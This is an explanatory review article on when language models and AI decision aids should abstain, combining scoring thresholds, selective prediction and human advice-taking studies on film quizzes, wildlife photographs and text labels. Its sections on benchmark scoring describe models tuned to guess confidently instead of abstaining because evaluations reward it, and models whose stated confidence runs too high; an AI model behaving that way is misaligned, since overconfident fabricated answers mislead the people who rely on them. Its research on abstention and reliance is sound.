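# Designing abstention in language models to match human decision-making in collaborative settings

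## What abstention is and how people rely on advice

An AI assistant abstains when it declines to answer a question because it lacks the knowledge or confidence to answer well. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant built on a language model whether a client can deduct the whole cost of some roof work this year or must spread it over several years. The assistant's candidate answer, "deduct it all now", has a 60% chance of being right. The assistant can give that answer without qualification. It can give a hedged answer, such as "I think it's all deductible now, but I'm not sure." It can ask whether the builders patched the old roof or put on a new one. Or it can abstain and leave the bookkeeper to work it out.

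The best choice depends on the bookkeeper as much as on the assistant. If she gets such questions right nine times in ten, an answer with a 60% chance of being right is more likely to mislead her than to help. If she has no idea, it is better than a coin toss. The choice also depends on whether she checks an answer given without caveats, whether she consults the tax guidance after "I'm not sure", and whether "I don't know" makes her more careful or just leaves her stuck. Engineers have a well-developed theory of when a machine should abstain, and psychologists have one of how people take advice. The two are rarely combined, and most of the difficulty in designing abstention is in connecting them.

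### Full abstention, partial abstention and refusal

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention in language models, treats abstention as a matter of degree. It assigns each pair of a question and a draft response a number from 0 to 1. At 1 the system withholds the response entirely, at 0 it returns the response unchanged, and anything in between is partial abstention, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." The bookkeeper's hedged answer also falls on this scale, but it is worth naming separately because, unlike a full abstention, it still gives the person an answer to follow.

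A model can also avoid committing to a specific answer by being vague. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about a date, which a model could answer with "Sometime in autumn" instead of a confident "September 30". They count omitting details, hedging and asking questions as ways to signal uncertainty. Asking differs from the other two because it postpones the choice of whether to abstain. Once the bookkeeper says that the builders only patched the roof, the assistant's confidence may rise from 60% to 95%, so it no longer has a reason to abstain.

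Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining by whether they concern the question, the model or human values. The question may be ambiguous, incomplete or beyond what anyone could know. The model may be too unsure of its output. An answer may also conflict with human values, for example by endangering somebody or breaching their privacy. In the formal scheme, a designer scores answerability, confidence and fit with human values separately. The model abstains fully if any score is zero and answers if all three are at the maximum. For anything in between, the designer has to choose a formula. Some existing systems just set a cut-off, which reduces the scale to a yes-or-no decision.

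Wen and colleagues and several other papers use "refusal" for this whole family, but here it means only declining for reasons of safety or policy. If the bookkeeper asks for help hiding a client's income and the assistant refuses, she learns nothing about how hard the question is. If it abstains on the roof question, she learns that the question was difficult for the assistant. Better tax knowledge would also let the assistant answer the roof question, but it would still refuse to help hide the income.

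### The threshold rule

The standard rule for when to abstain comes from scoring. Give the assistant 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and take away c points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that its answer is right, then answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × c

points. That is more than the 0 for abstaining exactly when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 3 the threshold is 3/4, so the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. On the roof question it would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, and should abstain. Lower the penalty to 1 and the same answer is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, so it should speak up. With no penalty the threshold is zero and any guess beats silence.

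The idea is old. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces it to C. K. Chow's work of 1970 on classifiers that may reject a case, and some national exams, among them the Indian engineering entrance test JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have docked marks for wrong answers on the same principle. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that one can equally leave errors at 0 and pay for abstaining. If an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, guessing pays above 75% and not below, which is the penalty of 3 in another form. (The 2025 preprint of that work prints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. Its own formula gives 3.)

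They object that most tests of language models set c at zero. A model that guesses when unsure then outscores an equally knowledgeable model that abstains, and developers tune their models to such scores. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question, with wording like "Answer only if you are > t confident". However, the open models that Moon tested barely responded to the stated threshold.

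Two parts of the rule need care when a person will use the answer. The first is p. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), for instance, uses the confidence a model states in words as p, but a stated 80% only helps if about 80% of the answers given at that confidence are right. This match between stated confidence and actual success is called calibration, and Wen and colleagues report that models' stated confidence tends to be too high.

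The plain threshold rule also scores an abstention as zero. That suits an exam, where nobody has to act on a question left blank. The bookkeeper still has a tax return to file, so if the model abstains, she decides herself, and the abstention is worth as much as her decision. Some newer advising rules replace the zero with the person's own accuracy, which the plain threshold rule leaves out.

### Coverage against accuracy

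Coverage is the share of cases the assistant answers. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the assistant's more confident answers are more often correct, raises accuracy on the answers that remain. Showing a system's output on some cases and withholding it on others is called selective prediction.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant faces 100 tax questions. It is 95% sure of its answers to 40 of them, 80% sure on another 40 and 60% sure on the last 20. It would get 38, 32 and 12 right, respectively.

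| Policy | Coverage | Accuracy when it answers | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 | Score, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 82% | 82 | 64 | 28 | −80 |
| Answer above 75% | 80% | 87.5% | 70 | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| Answer above 90% | 40% | 95% | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |

No policy is best in every column. Answering everything is best when the penalty for an error is low, the 75% threshold is best when the penalty is 3, and giving only near-certain answers is best when it is 9. Accuracy and coverage are therefore each of little use without the other. Wen and colleagues list measures that combine them. One is effective reliability, which is right answers minus wrong answers, divided by the total number of questions. It equals the c = 1 column divided by 100.

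Real leaderboards show the same reversal. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly.

The right penalty for an error depends on how the model is used. Kalai and colleagues remark that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. The harm also depends on whether anyone acts on the error, so choosing a penalty requires knowing what people do with advice.

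### How people weigh advice

Psychologists mostly study this with the judge-advisor design. A person, the judge, gives a first answer, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final one. When the answers are numbers, the shift has a simple measure called the weight of advice:

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone estimates the distance between two cities at 400 km, is advised that it is 500 km and settles on 440 km, they have moved 40% of the way toward the advice and given it a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it fully.

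If judge and advisor are about equally good and err independently, averaging their answers cancels part of the error, so the sensible benchmark is a weight on advice near 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found a lower average weight of 0.39. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, because people trust their own estimate more than somebody else's even when they have no reason to. The true figure may be below 0.39, because the pooled studies showed signs of publication bias and the usual formula counts a move away from the advice as zero.

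How much people used advice depended most on how the advisor was described to them. They gave advice a weight of 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The advice's actual accuracy did not independently predict how much people used it. Age, gender and culture made no detectable difference, although the data included few children or older people.

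An average can also mislead about individuals. Soll and Larrick, whose work *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* discusses, pointed out that an average weight of 0.3 may come from a mixture of quite different responses rather than from everyone moving 30% of the way. Many decisions also leave no room for partial movement. The bookkeeper, for example, either deducts the whole cost this year or she doesn't. In one experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants made a two-way choice about an image and then saw the choice of another person or an algorithm. When the advice contradicted them, they switched on 29.5% of trials, and they did so more often when the task was hard and when their first choice was wrong.

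That last pattern suggests that people have some sense of when they need help, which probably comes from their confidence. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to both confidence in one's first decision and little trust in the advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked 89 participants to watch a cloud of moving dots for half a second, mark the direction of movement and rate their own confidence. Participants then saw the direction chosen by one of seven artificial advisers, along with that adviser's confidence, before giving a final answer. The advisers were programmed agents, not language models, and each had a fixed profile, such as being more accurate or less confident than the participant.

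In the first of the two experiments, participants gave advice an average weight of 0.36, although the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants. They relied more on accurate advisers and on advice given with high confidence on that trial. They also relied more on advisers who were more confident overall, even though average confidence did not predict who was right. A difference in average confidence affected their reliance about as much as an equal difference in accuracy.

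Advice still helped, raising accuracy from 42% to 51%. People with the most accurate adviser gained 16 percentage points but ended 12 points below what an ideal reasoner could have reached with the same information. In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants their own and the adviser's accuracy and confidence, but the errors persisted. These experiments can't settle whether people treat language models the same way. If they do, users will give too much weight to an answer with a 60% chance of being right simply because it is unhedged, and showing them a table of the model's accuracy won't fully correct for this.

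### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the team

Reliance is acting on the assistant's answer. Whether reliance is good depends on whether the answer is right, which the weight of advice doesn't measure. A person who fully adopts the advice has a weight of 1 even when the advice is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice that would have helped.

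*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, measures under-reliance and over-reliance separately. The first measure is how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and a low value indicates under-reliance. The second is how often people stick to their own judgement when the advice is incorrect, and a low value indicates over-reliance. The same person can show both. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which novices tended towards over-reliance and experts towards under-reliance. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

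Abstention affects both errors. Withholding a wrong answer prevents the person from over-relying on it, but withholding a right answer deprives them of help. The goal is team accuracy, meaning how often the final decision is right when a person decides with the assistant's help. An assistant that answers 40% of cases with 95% accuracy may make for a worse team than one that answers every case with 82% accuracy, if the person does poorly on the 60% they must decide alone.

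### The assumption that abstention is neutral

To predict team accuracy, a designer has to specify what the person does when the model abstains. The usual assumption is that the person decides exactly as they would have without the model.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, point out that most earlier work takes this for granted or else models the person as a perfect maximiser. They also describe the calculation that rests on this assumption. Each case has a label from the model, a label from a person who worked alone, and a true label. The simulated team takes the model's label where the model is confident and the person's existing label where the model hands over, so no person ever sees the model abstain. The designer tries different cut-offs, keeps the most accurate one within some limit on people's workload, and reports the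 result as the team's accuracy.

The method is popular because old labels are plentiful and a computer can try thousands of cut-offs in the time it takes to recruit one participant. Bondi and colleagues could calculate from existing labels for the wildlife photographs in their own study that individual people were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%, and that a perfect chooser between the two would be right 99.4% of the time. Any gain over the model alone has to come from the pictures it passes to a person, and for those pictures the calculation uses judgements that people made under other conditions.

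In the earlier example of 100 tax questions, the assistant answers only when its confidence is above 75%. It answers 80 questions and gets 70 right. If the bookkeeper follows all of those answers and gets 14 of the remaining 20 right, as past records show she does on her own, the simulated team scores 84, compared with 82 if the assistant answered everything. The simulation gives the same score even if the abstention changes how well she does. If it unsettles her and she gets only 11 of the 20 right, the team actually scores 81, and abstaining has done harm. If it prompts her to look harder and she gets 17 right, the team scores 87.

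Bondi and colleagues list several reasons from psychology to expect people to react to an abstention: the framing of a task changes how people do it, people give a task more attention when it seems to demand it, and they weigh their own confidence against what they infer about someone else's. Telling people "The model was not sure about this one" could have all three effects. The theory of advice doesn't directly help predict which way people will react. As Wolczynski and colleagues note, it assumes there is always advice to weigh, and the weight of advice is undefined when there is none. They argue that users interpret an abstention using what they have been told about when the system answers and when it doesn't, so it is not an "isolated null event". The same knowledge could change how users treat the answers they do get, which the simulation also holds fixed.

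If the assumption fails, the forecast will be wrong and the machine will abstain on the wrong cases, because the designer also used the old labels to choose the cut-off. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes decision aids as often developed "in a vacuum", with designers optimising them on retrospective performance alone. Checking the assumption requires live participants, some of whom see the machine abstain while others judge the same cases without the machine.

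## People stop saying "I don't know" when an AI answer is available

When an assistant abstains, the person has to decide, and she can abstain too. The bookkeeper who is unsure about the roof can leave the entry open and ask a colleague. That habit protects her from some of her own errors, and it would protect her from the assistant's errors too if she kept it up when she had an AI answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 participants, which found that people mostly stop abstaining when an AI answer is available.

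### Six film questions and a wrong assistant

Every participant got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They typed their answers and could decline any question. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make something up. Step 3.5 Flash, the model they used, got nearly all the questions wrong.

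The researchers wanted wrong advice because good advice would have made the result harder to interpret. If an assistant is usually right, people who take its answers instead of saying "I don't know" are dividing the work sensibly.

In Study 1a, 314 people answered questions either alone or with a button that sent the question to the model. Two of the researchers sorted the responses by hand. They counted blanks, random typing and statements like "I don't know" as declining, and a tentative "green?" as an answer. People without the AI declined 36% of the time, while people with it declined 6% of the time. About one request in ten had failed to produce a reply, so Study 1b repeated the experiment with 310 new participants, using stored replies, three wrong ones per question. People declined 44% of the time without the AI and 3% with it.

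Neither study penalized wrong answers, so participants had nothing to gain by declining to answer. Copying the AI's reply was an easy way to give a response. The remaining studies are more informative because some of their participants had money at stake.

### Paying for accuracy

Studies 2 to 4 each randomized whether participants had access to AI advice and whether accuracy affected their pay. Those paid for accuracy earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. That is a penalty of c = 1, so they should have declined whenever they thought their answer was less than 50% likely to be right.

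Study 2 (812 participants) also asked people to rate their confidence after every question. Study 3 (843) dropped the ratings, in case they had encouraged guessing, and repeated the payment rule beside each question. Study 4 (853) kept that set-up but displayed the AI's answer automatically. The table gives percentages of all questions, and the percentage wrong is 100 minus the percentages right and declined.

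| Study | Accuracy pay | Right, no AI | Right, AI | Wrong, no AI | Wrong, AI | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 28 | 10 | 55 | 89 | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 33 | 17 | 46 | 81 | 21 | 2 |
| 3 | No | 28 | 11 | 41 | 88 | 32 | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | 27 | 16 | 32 | 76 | 41 | 8 |
| 4 | No | 27 | 7 | 38 | 92 | 35 | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 27 | 14 | 34 | 79 | 39 | 7 |

The AI led some people to give wrong answers when they would otherwise have been right or declined to answer. In Study 4 without pay, the share of wrong answers rose by 53 percentage points, while right answers fell by 20 points and declined questions by 33. The drop in declined questions therefore accounts for more of the extra errors than the drop in right answers does. These are net changes between groups, since nobody answered the same question both with and without the AI. In Study 2, where people declined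 less often even without the AI, the two drops contributed about equally.

People who could ask the AI were more confident but less accurate. In Study 2 without pay, average confidence was about 30 out of 100 for people on their own and 76 for those with AI access, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Pay raised the share of right answers among people with AI advice by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three studies. Paid participants also asked the AI less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2 and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Pay had much less effect on how often people declined to answer. It made no significant difference in Study 2. In Study 3, it raised the rate from 32% to 41% without the AI and from 2% to 8% with it. In Study 4, only the rise among people with AI advice, from 1% to 7%, was statistically significant.

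Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered a prediction that the AI would weaken the effect of pay on how often people declined to answer. None of the three studies supported this. Pay raised the rate of declining by a few points with or without the AI, while AI advice lowered it by much more. At the stated rates, the average paid participant in Study 4 would lose about 39 cents over the six questions with AI advice, compared with 4 cents without it.

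Study 4 also shows that people can be swayed by an answer they didn't ask for. Participants declined to answer less often, by about as much as in Study 3, even though people sometimes follow advice less when they haven't asked for it. Because the advice was always on the screen, paid participants could not improve by asking for it less often. They must have overridden it more, though Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether they did so from memory or by looking the answer up.

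### Confidence and the criterion for answering

*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) models how people decide whether to give or withhold an answer. A person thinks of their best answer, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that probability reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. This is the same threshold rule as before, with the person's own confidence as p.

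To test the model, Koriat and Goldsmith had 71 students answer 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, the students had to answer everything and rate their confidence. The second time, they could skip questions, and each right answer earned one shekel. A wrong answer cost some students one shekel and others ten. Koriat and Goldsmith then estimated the confidence threshold that best fitted each student's choices to answer or skip. The threshold averaged 0.61 when an error cost one shekel and 0.84 when it cost ten. The formula c/(1 + c), where c is the penalty in shekels, gives 0.50 and 0.91, so the students adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. A single threshold per student accounted for 92% of their decisions.

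A sensible criterion doesn't help if people's confidence is wrong. In a second experiment, 30 students got some ordinary questions and some misleading ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. The estimated criterion was about the same for both kinds, 0.68 and 0.63. But 75% of the answers students chose to give were right on ordinary questions, compared with 21% on misleading ones. Students still screened their answers to misleading questions by confidence, but it was a poor guide to which ones to drop.

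This leaves two explanations for the AI's effect in the film experiments. It may have lowered the criterion, so that people answered with less confidence than they would normally require, or it may have raised their confidence without changing the criterion. Marcoccia and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and suggest that a fluent answer lowers the criterion, but say their data can't separate this from trust in the AI or from a disruption of people's sense of doubt.

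The confidence ratings in Study 2 fit the other explanation better. Paid participants with AI advice were on average 74% confident, and someone who is really 74% confident should answer when the break-even point is 50%. A wrong AI answer would then have much the same effect as the question about Australia. The people who declined can't explain much of the confidence gap either. Even if those without the AI had rated every declined question at zero, their average for the questions they answered would have been only about 36%, still less than half the figure with the AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues that also supports this explanation. Participants' confidence in their own judgements tracked the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was gone.

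The test isn't conclusive, because people gave their ratings after answering and may have convinced themselves that the answer was right. Still, the difference matters to a designer. If the AI lowers people's criterion for answering, reminding them of the consequences of errors should help. If it raises their confidence, reminders will do little, and the assistant has to avoid creating false confidence by withholding the answer or stating how uncertain it is. In Study 3, a reminder on every question raised the rate of declining to answer to only 8%.

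### Cognitive surrender

The film quiz was an odd situation because its assistant was nearly always wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used an assistant that was right about half the time. The paper's three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, seven short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation either way.

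In the first experiment, people without the AI got 45.8% of the problems right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it had the correct answer and 31.5% when it didn't. They opened the chat on just over half of the problems. When they opened it and the advice was wrong, they followed the advice 79.8% of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, and people who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own reasoning.

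The 79.8% probably overstates how many people the AI misled. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to fall for anyway, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong, so some participants who "followed" the AI would have made the same mistake alone. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a safer measure.

If the assistant was right on half the problems, people with access to it averaged about 51% correct, slightly better than people alone. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate assistant, it would need to be right only about 36% of the time for them to match people working alone. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, since relying on a better system can be the best policy. However, people were poor at telling good answers from bad ones.

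People can get better at rejecting wrong advice. In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, plus immediate feedback after each problem. They overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed correct advice slightly more often. That improvement is larger than pay alone produced in the film studies. The feedback may be the reason, though the experiment didn't test pay and feedback separately. Most users of a real assistant don't get immediate feedback, and the bookkeeper might not hear from the tax office about the roof until a year later.

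Shaw and Nave did not measure declining, so their experiments can't show whether a half-right assistant also suppresses "I don't know". An older result suggests that having help within reach is not enough to suppress it. In a 2015 University of Waterloo study, about 100 people said whether they knew the answers to general-knowledge questions. Those with internet access were about 5% more likely to say they did not know, according to the university's *Access to the Internet makes us less willing to say we know things*. But as Evan Risko explains in *Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*, participants with access had to look up every answer they said they didn't know, so saying "I don't know" was how they got to the answer. In the film experiments, people could see an answer before deciding whether they knew. If that order explains the difference, an assistant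 could ask for the person's own view, including "no idea", before showing its answer. None of these experiments compared the two orders directly.

### When a wrong answer replaces "I don't know"

This gives designers another harm to weigh when deciding whether a model should answer. A wrong answer can mislead someone who would have been right, but it can also lead someone to commit to an answer when they would otherwise have held back and perhaps checked. A simulation built on old labels misses this second harm if the labelers had to label every case.

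The scoring from the threshold rule gives a rough idea of its size. Suppose that a person alone gets a share r of questions right and a share w wrong, and declines the rest. She earns r − c × w points per question. If she follows whatever the assistant tells her, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1 − p) × c. Showing the answer is then better than withholding it only when

p > (r + c × (1 − w)) / (1 + c).

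If a person never declines to answer, w = 1 − r and the formula reduces to p > r, meaning the assistant should show its answer if it is more likely to be right than she is. The paid participants without AI in Study 4, however, were right on 27% of questions, wrong on 34% and declined the rest. For them, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above 47% if c = 1, or above 56% if c = 3. A designer who knew only their 27% accuracy would set the threshold far too low.

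This calculation also assumes that abstention is neutral. The film experiments did not test that assumption, because they only compared an AI that always answers with no AI at all. Someone who gets "I don't know" from an AI after four fluent answers may decline more readily than she would alone, reasoning that if the AI can't answer, she can't either. Or she may guess, because she has become used to giving an answer. Wolczynski and colleagues distinguish the policy that determines when an AI abstains from what users learn about and experience of that policy, and a proper test would have to vary both. Without such a test, the claim that AI abstention would lead people to say "I don't know" again is a reasonable guess.

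The size of the effect may not generalize either. The researchers used only six questions, all of one type, and chose them so that one model would fail, but a few of the stored replies were correct by the researchers' own answer key. One of the three replies about the turtle in the animated film *Momo* was "green", which they accepted as correct. Three other models did far better when the researchers tested them on the same questions in July 2026. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right by that key, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three. All three got the question about Monica's car wrong.

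Participants may have been relying on the AI sensibly, because they didn't know that its advice was bad. Anyone whose usual chatbot would have given the right colour for the uniform had some reason to believe this one. If GPT-5.5 had supplied the answers, copying all of them would have scored 83%, compared with about 28% for people working alone. Withholding all six answers to keep people cautious would have served them badly in that case.

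The case for abstaining is strongest for questions like the one about Monica's car, where an otherwise capable model gives a confident wrong answer. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people still decline to answer such questions when the AI is usually right. They probably wouldn't decline more often than they did in this study, because a good record gives them more reason to believe the next answer. Better models will make these errors rarer, but users may be less likely to decline when one occurs.

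## Showing or hiding the uncertain guess: wildlife photographs and text labels

An assistant that abstains usually still has a best guess, such as "deduct it all now" when the bookkeeper's assistant withholds its advice on the roof. The designer can announce the abstention or not, and can show the guess or hide it. Bondi and colleagues tested all four combinations with human participants, using an image classifier instead of a language model.

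### How the classifier chose what to hand over

The pictures came from Snapshot Serengeti, a wildlife project that uses motion-triggered cameras. Wind and heat also trigger the cameras, so about seven in ten pictures contain no animal. The classifier is meant to remove those pictures before volunteers identify the species. It scores each picture from 0 (no animal) to 1 (animal).

The system hands over every picture whose score falls between two cut-offs. The researchers chose the pair that did best in the usual simulation with old labels, within a limit on how many pictures the system could hand over. The interval between the cut-offs doesn't have to be centred on 0.5. If the classifier mostly erred by missing distant animals, for instance, the best interval might run from 0.2 to 0.5.

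Bondi and colleagues chose to hand over about 1% of pictures to people, which they estimated would cut the human work from 302 hours a month to about 3. On a test set of roughly 150,000 pictures, the classifier handed over 1,297. It was right on 97.8% of the pictures it kept and would have been right on only 57.7% of those it handed over, so the interval selected harder pictures.

### Four messages

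The 198 participants, recruited online, practised on ten pictures with the classifier's help and then judged 80 that it had handed over. They saw no message with 20 of these pictures, "AI model deferred" with another 20, the classifier's guess with another 20, and both with the remaining 20. The researchers chose the pictures so that the guess was right half the time, and they varied which pictures went with which message.

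People were right on 58.4% of pictures when they saw no message and 61.9% when told only that the model had abstained. The published averages imply about 57% when they saw only the model's guess and about 59% when they saw both. Telling people about the abstention therefore improved their accuracy and showing them the guess reduced it, with no sign that either effect depended on the other.

Bondi and colleagues suspect that the announcement made people expect a difficult picture and concentrate harder, though they didn't record how long anyone took. Part of the 3.5-point gap may instead come from people doing worse without a message. Participants knew that the system handed over some pictures, but not that it had handed over all 80, so they may have assumed that a picture without a message was easy and looked at it less carefully.

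The gap is also small in practice. It amounts to about 45 extra correct answers on the 1,297 pictures. In the tax example, where the assistant abstains on 20 of 100 questions, it would be less than one extra correct answer, but making an announcement takes almost no effort.

### Why the guess did more harm than good

The more often people are right on their own, the less a correct guess can help them and the more a wrong one can hurt. Without a message, people were right on about 66% of the pictures the classifier had judged correctly and about 51%, no better than chance, of those it had misjudged. Seeing only the guess raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on the pictures the classifier got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong.

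Suppose a participant judges 120 pictures, and the classifier's guess is right on 60 of them. On her own, she gets 40 of those 60 right and 30 of the other 60, for a total of 70. She therefore disagrees with the classifier on 20 pictures where it is right and 30 where it is wrong. If seeing the guess makes her switch on one disagreement in five, she gains 4 correct answers and loses 6, and ends up with 68.

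This can happen even if she isn't especially gullible about wrong guesses. In the experiment, right guesses corrected about 15% of the judgements that would have been wrong, and wrong guesses spoiled about 17% of those that would have been right. The rates are nearly equal, but there were more right judgements to spoil than wrong ones to correct.

Bondi and colleagues attribute the overall harm to the fact that people and the classifier tend to err on the same pictures. That overlap does limit what a right guess can add, but it limits the damage from a wrong guess just as much. If the participant's errors had nothing to do with the classifier's, she would get 35 right in each group of 60. She would then gain 5 answers and lose 7, and still end up with 68. When she switches at the same rate s in both groups, the change in her accuracy is

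s × (classifier's accuracy − her accuracy),

whatever the overlap. The guess hurt mainly because it was right half the time and people did slightly better than that. This is the earlier rule for people who never decline, p > r, in another form. Following the guess only some of the time makes the effect smaller but doesn't change its direction.

Shared errors can still do harm if people switch more often on the pictures that fool the classifier. They might, because people conform more when they are unsure. Seeing the guess raised agreement with the classifier by 11.6 points when people's confidence was low and by 4.5 points when it was high. A blurry shape on the horizon is hard for both people and the classifier, so people are likely to be unsure when the guess is bad. The difference between 15% and 17% is weak evidence of this because it is so small.

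Based on the gains and losses in the experiment, showing the guess alone would leave people's accuracy unchanged if the guess were right 63% of the time. In normal use, the guess would be right on 57.7% of the pictures handed over, so showing it would lower people's accuracy on those pictures by roughly 0.7 points. The loss in the experiment was larger, about 1.8 points, because the researchers had balanced the right and wrong guesses.

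Adding "deferred" to the guess seems to have worked as a warning. When people saw only a wrong guess, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, well below chance, but it stayed near 50% when they also saw the deferral message. People who saw both still did worse overall than those who saw only the deferral message.

### Shared errors with language models

Language models also share many of people's errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possible lies by AI systems and plans that might be unsafe. The majority answer of three people working without help was right on about 76% of the items that Anthropic's Sonnet model got right, and on 36.7% of those it got wrong. This gap is much larger than the one for the wildlife pictures.

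Another group saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with no sign of which one the model preferred. Their accuracy was 7.3 points higher on the items Sonnet got right, but they got only 20.6% of the items it got wrong. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. Even so, hiding the model's preference didn't keep people from sharing it. On two of the eight data sets, the researchers looked at cases where the model's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right. Of the people who picked a listed candidate, only 11% on one data set and 16% on the other picked the right one.

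Shared errors also reduce the highest accuracy a person and a model could reach together. In the example with 120 pictures, at least one of the participant and the classifier is right on 90. If their errors were independent, at least one would be right on 95.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show why even a perfectly rational person may struggle to get near that ceiling. In their basic model, a person and an AI each have a noisy estimate of some quantity, and the person doesn't know exactly how good the AI's estimate is. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth that the person is willing to assume (covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together). Let γ be the largest possible covariance between the two errors, and v the fraction of the variance in the person's own estimate that is noise. There is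 a way of using the AI that is sure to reduce the person's expected squared error only if

γ < δ × v.

If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any positive δ is enough. But a skilled forecaster has a small v, so even slightly correlated errors can remove the guarantee. Byun and Wilder found error correlations between people and OpenAI's GPT-5 of 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science results. They tried prompts that asked the model to think differently from people, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative.

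### Laptops, jackets and unnoticed influence

In the wildlife experiment, a wrong guess lowered people's scores by less than 9 points. The drop was three times as large in a text-labelling experiment in *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023). Participants read 30 phrases and decided whether each writer wanted a laptop or a jacket. Twenty phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". The researchers scripted the "software" that helped them. It always gave the right label for clear phrases. For ambiguous ones, it gave one group the right label, a second group no label and a third group the wrong label.

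The 108 participants included in the analysis were right on 76% of the ambiguous phrases when they saw correct suggestions, 69% when they saw none and 42% when they saw wrong ones. At those rates, showing uncertain suggestions would beat withholding them only if more than about 79% of the suggestions were correct. That threshold is rough, because the groups had only about 36 people each and the 7-point gain from correct suggestions wasn't statistically significant. Nobody did the task without the software, so the experiment can't show whether the abstentions themselves changed how people worked.

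Many participants said the suggestions hadn't influenced them, including 47% of those who got correct suggestions and 56% of those who got wrong ones. Some were probably right, especially in the first group, where the suggestions changed less than one answer per person on average. But the denials in the second group can't all be accurate. If that 56% had done as well as people without suggestions, the rest would have had to get fewer than one in ten ambiguous phrases right to bring the group's average down to 42%. The standard deviation of the scores would then have been at least 30 points, but it was 21. Asking users whether a guess swayed them is therefore a poor way to find out whether it is safe to show.

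### What the equal ratings can show

Papenmeier and colleagues also asked participants to rate the software from 1 to 7, and found no significant differences between the groups.

| Software on ambiguous phrases | Performance | Competence | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 6.00 | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| No label | 5.89 | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong label | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.88 |

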